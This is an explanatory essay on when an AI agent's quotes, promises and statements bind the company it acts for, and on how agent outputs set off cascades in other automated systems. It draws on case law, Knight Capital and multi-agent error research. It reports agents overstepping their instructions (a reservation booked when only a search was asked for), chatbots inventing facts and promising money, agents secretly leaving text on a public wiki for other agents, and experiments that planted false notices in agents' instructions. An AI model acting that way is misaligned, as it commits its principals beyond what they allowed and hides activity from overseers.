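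Someone who receives an email honestly labelled as written by AI may still not know who is responsible for it or whom to complain to. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that introduced itself as AI and said its task was to turn $4.75 into $10 within 24 hours. Its rules forbade it to claim to be human or to use its operator's identity.

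## When an agent's promise or statement binds the party it acts for

A message can also be a commitment, meaning that it gives its recipient a legal or moral claim on the principal. In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto about selling back his BMW X3, and the dealership's chatbot offered him $27,162.79 and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee later phoned to withdraw the offer, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). The chatbot had apparently confused what Giacomelli still owed on the car with what the dealership would pay for it. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, nonetheless called the figure quite reasonable.

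The dealership agreed to pay after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, and the Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* attributes the change of mind to media scrutiny. No court had to decide whether the offer was binding. The answer would probably have depended on whether Giacomelli had accepted the offer before the phone call and whether he should have realised it was a mistake.

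### Why the law treats an AI agent as a tool

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control, such as a sales clerk. An AI agent doesn't qualify. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. An employer can sue a clerk who ignores instructions, but a program has no legal duties and no money to pay damages.

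A principal isn't freed from an agent's promise or statement because the agent is software. If a shop's till prints the wrong price, nobody asks whether the till had authority to print it. Legislatures have written similar reasoning into statutes, mainly to stop people from arguing that a contract needs a human mind on each side.

The main US example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14, reproduced in full in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. It also allows a program and a person to form one. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes acts carried out through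 software. For example, if a company programs a computer to order goods when stocks run low, the order is the company's own.

The Act calls such programs "electronic agents" but still treats them as tools. Under Section 14, the wholesaler can't escape the $12 quote just because no employee saw it. The section leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, which also determines whether the quote was an offer and whether the mistake matters.

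The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024, is a template for national legislation. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing an automated system's actions applies first. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The law explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do.

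*Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026) reports that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The person suing still has to show why the company is liable, such as a broken contract or a careless statement.

### Offer and acceptance

A contract usually forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, each side must also give or promise something in return. Courts look at what a reasonable recipient would have understood, not at what the sender privately intended. This makes the rules fairly easy to apply to software, because courts don't have to attribute intentions to it.

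A catalogue that lists prices normally only invites customers to place orders, which the seller can refuse. A specific reply to a specific customer is more likely to be an offer. In *Fairmount Glass Works v. Crunden-Martin Woodenware* (1899), a buyer asked for a price on ten carloads of jars, and the seller quoted prices "for immediate acceptance". A Kentucky court held that this was an offer. The wholesaler's agent was also answering a request for a stated quantity, so its email is probably an offer too if it left nothing important to settle.

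An agent may take away a seller's right to withdraw an offer by adding a friendly phrase. In most US states, a seller can normally withdraw an offer until the buyer accepts. But under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant who promises in a signed record to keep an offer for goods open is bound for the stated time, up to three months, even if the buyer paid nothing for the promise. An email with the company's name at the bottom may well count as signed, so a wholesaler whose agent adds "this price is good until the end of the month" to such an email may lose its right to withdraw. In Germany, an offer generally binds the person who made it unless they have said otherwise.

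### Authority and ratification

To decide whether an employee's promise binds the employer, courts ask whether the employee had authority to make it. That authority can be actual, which comes from what the employer tells the employee, or apparent, which comes from what the employer leads outsiders to believe. Suppose a company puts a clerk on its sales desk and secretly forbids sales below $18. If the clerk agrees to $12, the clerk lacks actual authority, but a customer who reasonably believes that sales clerks can set prices may still hold the company to the deal.

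These rules apply to software only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. A limit hidden in an agent's instructions shouldn't protect the wholesaler any more than a secret instruction to a clerk would. A clear notice that the agent can discuss products but can't agree prices would protect the wholesaler much better, because it changes what customers can reasonably believe about the agent's authority.

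Vogel describes an agent that exceeded its user's instructions. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open restaurant reservations. It booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant presumably could not have known that he had asked only for a search. Whether the assistant's maker should repay him is a separate question that may depend on its terms of service.

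A Chinese court did treat a chatbot's lack of authority as important. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that in June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he showed that the campus didn't exist, the chatbot promised him compensation of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that AI could not make a legally binding expression of intent and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The user also hadn't shown any harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions.

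Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026 and takes it to mean that AI providers are not bound by promises their systems hallucinate. That result is sensible for a general chatbot that offers money nobody meant to offer. The wholesaler would be taking a risk by relying on it, because the wholesaler gave its agent the job of quoting prices. A court could use the Model Law's phrase "for that purpose" to distinguish the two cases.

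A principal can also approve an unauthorised promise afterwards (ratification), either expressly or by its conduct, as long as it knows the important facts. If the sales manager sees a purchase order at $12 and ships the goods anyway, the wholesaler will have trouble objecting to the price later. If an automated warehouse ships them before anyone sees the price, nobody has knowingly approved that price, though the shipment might still count as accepting the customer's order.

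### Promissory estoppel

Somebody who relies on a promise may have a claim even if no contract has formed. The best-known US statement of this rule, promissory estoppel, is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. It makes a promise binding if:

1. The person who made it should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act, or to hold back from acting.
2. It did have that effect.
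3. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

The court may also limit the remedy, for instance to the money the other person spent.

In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a paving firm bid $7,131.60 for part of a school building job, and a contractor used that figure in his own winning bid. The next day, the firm told him the price was a mistake and refused to do the work for that amount. He eventually paid another firm $10,948.60. The California Supreme Court awarded him the $3,817 difference because he had reasonably relied on the first firm's bid, even though he hadn't accepted it before the firm withdrew it.

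The wholesaler could face a similar claim if the customer used the $12 price in its own bid. But the court in *Drennan* also said that a contractor couldn't reasonably rely on a bid if he had reason to believe it was a mistake.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A principal can also be liable for a careless false statement that contains no promise. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body.

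Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and a return flight for $845.38, then applied for the discount well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

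To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Air Canada made it negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

The tribunal found all five. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part more than another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't submit the relevant ones, so the decision doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

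Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages calculation contains two $10 errors, both in Air Canada's favour. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outbound flight should have come to $464.23, not $474.23. Correcting both errors would raise the damages to $670.88.

The legal basis for the award is also a little unclear. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said it wanted to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt said they would not have made the last-minute trip at full fare, so a strict calculation would refund both fares and subtract the flights' value to Moffatt. The tribunal instead awarded the discount the chatbot had described, which is closer to enforcing a promise. The law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level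 decision with rather superficial analysis. It doesn't bind other courts, but its main point, that a company is responsible for what its own website tells customers, would be hard to dispute.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a weightier decision and involved much more money. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing orders on it. B2C2, a trading firm, also traded there by software.

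1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its order program, which then stopped placing new orders for ether, a cryptocurrency priced in bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, the exchange ran short of orders.
3. On 19 April, the exchange's software concluded that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
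4. B2C2's software had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used a preset one of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.3 ether in 13 trades. That ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the changes to the accounts.

Quoine had a full record of the earlier balances and the access to restore them, so it was technically able to undo the trades. But under its own terms, filled orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued, and the court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. The court left the amount of damages to be decided later.

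The programs had formed valid contracts even though neither side knew beforehand that the trades would happen or what the price would be. Quoine argued that the traders had bought ether by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake about a fundamental term can make a contract void if the other party knew of it. If the other party did not know but should have, the contract may be voidable, meaning a court can set it aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

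To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at the person who had programmed its software, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. It also held that the traders were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

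Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the trades be set aside. B2C2 emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so the company recognised the error as soon as a person looked. Mance thought the court should ask what a human trader would have concluded if told what had happened. His approach seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 could have returned the bitcoin without loss. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand, which matters a good deal on an exchange.

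The majority's test also depends on the program always giving the same output for the same input. A language model often doesn't, and nobody at the wholesaler chose $12. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the law of mistake should deal with such systems when no human is involved, a question the court did not have to decide.

For a mistaken quote, though, the recipient's knowledge matters most. If a human buyer reads "$12", a court can ask whether the price looked wrong to the buyer. If purchasing software accepts the quote under a rule written months earlier, such as "buy at any price below $15", a court following the majority's approach would look at what the person who wrote the rule knew. That person may never have thought about misquoted prices. The wholesaler could therefore find it harder to escape a deal accepted by software than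 one accepted by a person.

### The $12 quote over time

Suppose the market price of the product is $20 and the customer has spent $600 on leaflets advertising it. Expectation damages would put the customer in the position it would have been in if the wholesaler had kept its word, which for 500 units means paying it 500 × ($20 − $12) = $4,000. Reliance damages would put the customer back where it was before it relied on the quote, so they would cover the $600.

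| When the wholesaler acts | Its likely position under US law | What it may owe |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the quote | It can withdraw the offer | Nothing |
| After someone reads it but before acceptance | It can usually withdraw, unless it promised to keep the price open or the customer reasonably relied on it | Nothing, $600 or more |
| After acceptance | It has a contract, unless it can escape because of the mistake | $4,000 |
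| After the customer resells | The same, but a third party now has an interest | $4,000, and possibly further losses |

A message recall that deletes the quote before anyone reads it would probably solve the problem, because a customer can't accept an offer it doesn't know about. But in the wholesaler's case, the customer's software read the quote when it arrived. If that software can also place orders, it may form a contract within seconds, and under section 14 it doesn't matter that no person was aware of it.

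Once the buyer has read the quote, the wholesaler has to tell the buyer that it is withdrawing the offer. Deleting the email may not be enough, because a buyer who remembers the offer and hasn't heard otherwise can still accept it. Under the traditional rule for letters, an acceptance takes effect when the buyer sends it, but a withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives, so a withdrawal already on its way can be too late. Courts have not settled whether this rule applies to email.

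If the customer relied on the price before accepting the offer, section 90 might entitle the customer to the $600. A court could award more, as *Drennan* shows. If the customer also let the rival's $19 offer lapse and now has to pay $20, it has lost another $500, which brings its reliance loss to $1,100.

After acceptance, the wholesaler can still propose a new price, but the customer doesn't have to agree. If the wholesaler refuses to deliver, the customer can buy the goods elsewhere for $10,000 and claim the extra $4,000. The customer can't normally claim the cost of the leaflets as well, because it would have paid for them even if the wholesaler had delivered.

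Suppose the customer has promised the goods to its own client at $15. If the wholesaler delivers at $12, the customer makes $1,500. If the customer has to buy at $20 instead, it loses $2,500, so the difference is still $4,000. If it can't find replacement goods in time, its client may also suffer a loss. The wholesaler may have to cover the customer's resulting liability if the wholesaler had reason to foresee that liability.

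If the wholesaler has already delivered the goods, it may be unable to get them back once the customer resells them. In US law, a client who buys them in good faith generally keeps them, even if a court could have set aside the original sale. The wholesaler can then only pursue the customer for money. Similarly, Mance said in *Quoine* that a court could have refused to undo the original trade if B2C2's software had sold the bitcoin on to an innocent buyer.

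### Whether the wholesaler could escape the mistake

Courts are most willing to set a contract aside when the other side noticed the mistake or should have. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per skin, which cut the price to about a third. The buyer lost because the earlier negotiations had all been per skin, and the court held that the buyer must have known the offer was wrong. In a 2005 Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, customers who ordered laser printers listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854 also lost.

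A large error makes it easier to infer that the buyer knew, but size alone doesn't decide the outcome. The price in *Quoine* was about 250 times the market rate, and the trades stood. A quote of $12 is 43% below the wholesaler's usual price. A buyer who had paid $21 last month and had just received an offer of $19 should probably have asked about it, but a new customer in a market where prices vary widely might reasonably assume $12 was a promotional price.

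US courts may also set a contract aside if enforcing it would be unconscionable, even if the other party had no reason to suspect a mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The California Supreme Court found that the advertisement was an offer and that a customer had accepted it, but let the dealer out of the sale. The wholesaler's pricing error is larger in percentage terms, but $4,000 might be a small loss for a large company, and a court could decide that a business that lets software send unchecked quotes should bear the risk of mistakes. A court that releases the wholesaler can still make it pay for the leaflets.

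The Model Law includes an optional article on unexpected actions. Under that article, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the customer could not rely on the quote if the wholesaler couldn't reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler didn't expect it. Language models are known to make mistakes with numbers, so the wholesaler might be unable to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the quote, even if it could show that the customer should have known it was unexpected.

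The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives the wholesaler only limited help with errors. Section 10 lets an individual cancel a mistaken order placed through a company's software if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error and return what they received without having benefited from it. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 could use this rule, but a company whose own software makes the error cannot and has to rely on the general law of mistake. The Act does help a company that agreed an error-checking procedure with its customer and followed it, if the customer didn't follow it and would have caught the error by doing so.

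A disclaimer protects a company only if it becomes part of the contract. Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website reserving the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that this statement was not part of Quoine's contract with B2C2. The contract described filled orders as irreversible. A notice on a separate page that "our assistant may make mistakes" could fail for the same reason. It would also be too vague for customers to know which prices to distrust.

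Writing "subject to confirmation by our sales team" in the quote itself would work much better. The email would then only invite an order. The customer's order would be the offer, and the wholesaler would accept it by confirming. A customer who spends money before confirmation would also have a weaker claim under section 90, because the wholesaler hasn't yet promised anything. But if another program automatically confirms every order, the wholesaler loses most of this protection, because that confirmation would probably complete the contract at $12.

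Conditional quotes can also lose sales, because a buyer who has to tell its own client a price by noon may prefer a rival's firm offer of $19 to an uncertain $18. A company could make a quote conditional only when it departs from the company's price list. Regular trading partners could also agree in advance on how to handle errors. The European Law Institute, a research body, is preparing standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of these terms that the institute has not yet approved.

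### When a lawful withdrawal is still wrong

A company can be legally free to withdraw and still wrong someone by doing so. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases the duty to keep a promise on the value of assurance. Roughly, someone who deliberately assures another person that they will do something, knowing that the person wants this assurance, must do it unless that person releases them or there is a special justification for not doing it. This holds even if the person who received the assurance hasn't spent anything in reliance on it.

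Suppose a sales manager tells a worried buyer by phone that a correctly quoted price of $20 will hold until Friday. On Thursday the market rises, and the manager withdraws the offer. The buyer had not accepted it or spent anything, and the manager had signed nothing, so the law would probably allow the withdrawal. But the buyer had stopped worrying because of the manager's promise, and on Scanlon's account the manager wronged the buyer by breaking it.

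The mistaken $12 quote is different because nobody at the wholesaler meant to give that assurance. Scanlon has two weaker principles that fit better. People should take care not to create false expectations that could cause others significant loss, and if they carelessly create one, they should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Even if a court would not require it to, the wholesaler therefore ought to check its agent's prices, warn the customer as soon as it finds an error and offer to pay for the leaflets, though it doesn't necessarily have to sell at $12.

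### Buying out a commitment

Commitments are arguably not very hard to undo, because the principal can usually pay to get out of them. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a legal duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. This is largely right for ordinary goods. A payment of $4,000 lets the customer buy the same 500 units elsewhere at no extra cost, and many businesses would happily accept it. In this respect, the wrong price is much easier to deal with than the leaked spreadsheet.

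But a buyout is compensation, and the principal can't always get one on its own terms. The customer can refuse to settle, and a dispute takes time. Moffatt first applied for the discount in November 2022 and won the case 15 months later. The courts took almost three years to decide that Quoine was liable, and even then had not set the amount. The trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because it had become so much more expensive by the first judgment that doing so would have caused the company substantial hardship.

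Some commitments have no obvious market price. If a travel agent's software promises a family a wheelchair-accessible hotel room and none exists when they arrive, a refund won't restore the week they lost. Courts also tend not to compensate for lost profits that are too uncertain to prove. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a customer with a good case might reasonably give up if only $4,000 is at stake.

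An agent can also make the same mistake many times. If it sends the $12 quote to 50 customers and each accepts 500 units, buying them all out would cost the wholesaler $200,000. The wholesaler would do far better to contact them before they reply. A customer might settle for an apology and $600 for the leaflets in the first hour, but will probably want the full $4,000 a week later, after promising the goods to its own client.

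## How an agent's output sets off other automated systems

The customer's purchasing software read the wholesaler's $12 quote before any person did. Suppose it follows a rule to order 500 units whenever a supplier quotes less than $15. Within a few minutes, that one email could lead to all of this:

1. The purchasing software sends the wholesaler an order.
2. The wholesaler's order system confirms the order and reserves the stock.
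3. The reservation takes the stock below its minimum level, so an inventory program orders 600 more units from the manufacturer.
4. The customer's catalogue program calculates a new retail price from the $12 cost and publishes it.
5. A rival shop's price-matching program finds that price and lowers its own.

An agent's output, such as an email or a changed record, can start a cascade of responses in other automated systems. Software called a trigger watches for a certain kind of output and starts an automatic response when one appears. That response produces outputs of its own, which can set off further triggers.

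### Common triggers

| Output | Trigger | Automatic response | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's system marks an order as paid | An event notification to the warehouse | The warehouse reserves the goods and prints a label | A low-stock alert orders more from a supplier |
| An agent merges a change to a program's code | A deployment service | The new version goes live | Other programs that use it start to fail or behave differently |
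| A supplier emails a price | A purchasing rule | The buyer's software places an order | The supplier's software confirms and ships |
| An agent asks a question | Another company's agent | The second agent replies | The first agent answers the reply |

An event notification is a short message that one service sends another when something happens, so the second doesn't have to keep checking. Merging a change means adding it to the main copy of a program's code. Many companies deploy merged code automatically once it passes its tests, so an agent that merges a change may also release it to customers, even though its tool call specifies only the merge.

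Anyone who can read a fixed rule can predict its response, but a language-model agent's reply is harder to predict and may come much later. OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, by default prompts an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which can include answering email. Agents can also affect one another without sending messages. For example, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents left text on a public wiki that other agents read.

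### Why the first agent can't see the chain

When the wholesaler's agent sends the quote, its email tool returns a result such as "sent", and the agent's task is over. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists poor visibility into tools among the causes of agent failures, for example when an agent can't read all the logs from code it ran. In a cascade, many of the logs belong to somebody else. The customer has the record of why its software placed the order, and the wholesaler may never have heard of the rival shop.

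The receiving organisation has the same difficulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an error in one organisation's agent can spread into another's network by a route the second organisation can neither see nor control.

Even within one company, an agent's developer may not know what the agent's output sets off. Event notifications are popular partly because a team can add a new automated reaction to them without changing the service that sends them or asking the people who run it. So a test that found no harmful reactions may be out of date a month later.

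### How a reversal can start a second cascade

Cancelling an order can also set off other systems. If the wholesaler cancels the order for 500 units, its inventory program may cancel the manufacturer's order, for a fee, because too much stock is now on the way. The customer's software may record a failed delivery and move the wholesaler down its list of suppliers. A saga, which runs compensating steps in reverse order, covers only the steps that its developer knew about.

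Reversing a code change has similar risks. Suppose an agent's change goes live, breaking one page of a site and converting the customer database to a new format. Someone then reverts the change, and the deployment service automatically restores the old version. The old version can't read the new format, so the whole site stops working.

It is therefore usually safer to pause the triggers first, find out which steps have already happened, and then reverse those steps. The wholesaler has the authority to pause its own inventory program but not the customer's catalogue.

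### A branching model

A simple model shows why some cascades stay small and others don't. Suppose each action triggers *m* further actions on average. The first action leads to *m* actions in the next round, *m*² in the round after that, and so on. After *n* further rounds, the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ⁿ.

If *m* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last on average, and the total approaches 1/(1 − *m*). For *m* = 0.8, that is 5 actions. If *m* is above 1, the total keeps growing.

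| Further rounds | Total actions if *m* = 0.8 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 11 | 171 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 21 | Nearly 10,000 |

If a round takes ten seconds, the cascade with *m* = 1.5 reaches 32 actions in one minute and nearly 10,000 in just over three minutes. Small changes in *m* also matter when it is just below 1. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the eventual total from 5 actions to 10, so adding one trigger to a busy notification could have a large effect.

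These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely. If the number of responses to each action follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, about 42% of cascades die out by themselves even when *m* is 1.5. Three tests in a row would all end harmlessly about 7% of the time, and a company could easily conclude from them, wrongly, that its agent is safe to connect.

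### Loops, shared resources and correlated failures

The model assumes that *m* stays the same and that triggers respond independently. Real systems often violate both assumptions.

In a loop, an action eventually triggers itself again. If two agents each answer every message from the other, *m* is exactly 1 and the exchange never ends by itself. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is under 7,000 tokens a day, which costs little and is easy to overlook. The loop could have done much more harm if each message had also triggered an action in a third system.

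Shared resources can stop a cascade or make it worse. When the wholesaler runs out of stock, its system can no longer fill orders, and that branch ends. But programs often retry failed requests. If a customer's request passes through three programs on its way to an overloaded database, and each program makes up to three attempts, the database can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. These retries raise *m* when the database is least able to handle more requests.

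Correlated failures leave the average unchanged but make extreme outcomes far more likely. Suppose ten customers receive a badly formatted price list, and each customer's software has a 10% chance of misreading it and placing an order. On average, they place one order. If the ten programs fail independently, the chance that all ten place an order is one in 10 billion. If they are copies of one program, so that either all of them misread the list or none do, the chance is one in ten. Agents that different companies build on the same few language models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

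### Knight Capital

The best-measured example of automated actions running out of control comes from the stock market, long before today's AI agents. It involved Knight Capital, a US broker that in 2012 handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes the incident in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

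Knight's routing program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in that program, Power Peg, had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the company moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked. On 1 August, this happened:

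1. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
2. The market opened at 9.30. Orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.
3. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so further customer orders now activated it there.
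4. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

Removing a new release is a normal response when something breaks on the day it goes live. It made matters worse here because the staff didn't yet know which code was sending the orders. They also made the change while the system was still trading.

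The trades affected people who had no dealings with Knight. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Correcting the code could not reverse these effects. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

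In the model's terms, Knight's failure was mostly one program repeating itself, with little branching from firm to firm. The loss also reflects how much money passes through a large broker, so it doesn't indicate what a typical agent's mistake would cost. The lack of a working stop condition is the part of the failure most likely to recur with agents.

### Errors passing between language-model agents

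An agent that reads another agent's output might catch a mistake that a fixed rule would miss. However, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent, whereas a human colleague might question it. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested groups of agents in six widely used frameworks. They put one plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in groups where some agents were assigned to review the work.

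How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, where a central agent hands out work to the others, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole group. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of the group in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only through the central agent.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model that resembles the branching one. An error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the chance that an agent adopts an error from another agent whose output it reads, *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the error, and *ρ* depends on who reads whom. For groups in which agents broadcast to one another, the researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. If six agents all read one another, *ρ* is 5 and *βρ* is 1.85, so errors would spread quickly and rarely disappear. The condition doesn't cover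 one-way chains, where *ρ* is 0 but an error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end. Xie and colleagues saw errors advance this way in their tests of chains.

False claims spread much less when the researchers inserted them as plain messages rather than in an agent's instructions. In nearly every setting, a claim inserted as a message reached the final result in under 12% of runs. Agents apparently question some of what they read, but they have little reason to question their own instructions.

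In another test, Xie and colleagues corrected an error at different times. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. Some increase was inevitable, because the measure counts bad material produced before the correction. The figures indicate how much more there is to repair after a later correction, but they don't show that agents resist later corrections more strongly.

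Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested how false information affects groups of agents answering questions that require combining facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models and six ways of organising the group. False information in an input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without the false information, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained it. A better model is therefore only a partial defence against a bad common source, such as an outdated price list.

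*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It reports that teams amplified errors 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, but 4.4 times when a coordinator did. These figures estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, which is a more direct measure. Teams with some form of checking did better on both measures. But errors spread far from the central agents in Xie and colleagues' tests, so a company that relies on one coordinator should check that coordinator most carefully.

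Passing work from one agent to another can also reduce errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent revised what the earlier ones had written. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of tracked claims were corrected and 7.3% got worse. The agents also removed or wrongly "corrected" some good material, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

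Some of that improvement may come from the choice of models. Each model's average matches the average for one position in the chain, so the main runs seem to have used the same order every time, with the model that had the lowest error score third. Still, tracking individual claims suggests that later agents did fix many mistakes.

The results are compatible if agents catch errors mainly when they have something to check them against. A model's training data includes a great deal about DNA, so it can recognise a false statement about it, but the model has no independent information about a company's data sources or what a wholesaler meant to charge. If the customer's agent has the old invoice, it might notice that $12 is far below last month's $21, but otherwise it can't tell the wrong quote from a right one.

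### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how many actions a program may take in a given time, which gives people more time to catch its mistakes. If the wholesaler's agent sends the $12 quote to 50 customers, buying them all out could cost $200,000. With a limit of ten quotes an hour, a sales manager who spots the mistake after an hour would have to buy out only ten customers, for at most $40,000. On a normal day, though, the same limit makes the last customers wait more than four hours for a correct price.

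A circuit breaker stops a program automatically when its behaviour passes a set limit. The usual software version counts failed calls to another service. After too many failures, it blocks further calls for a while, then lets one through to see whether the service has recovered. This prevents the 27-fold retries described above. For an agent, the limit could instead apply to money committed, messages sent or orders placed per customer request.

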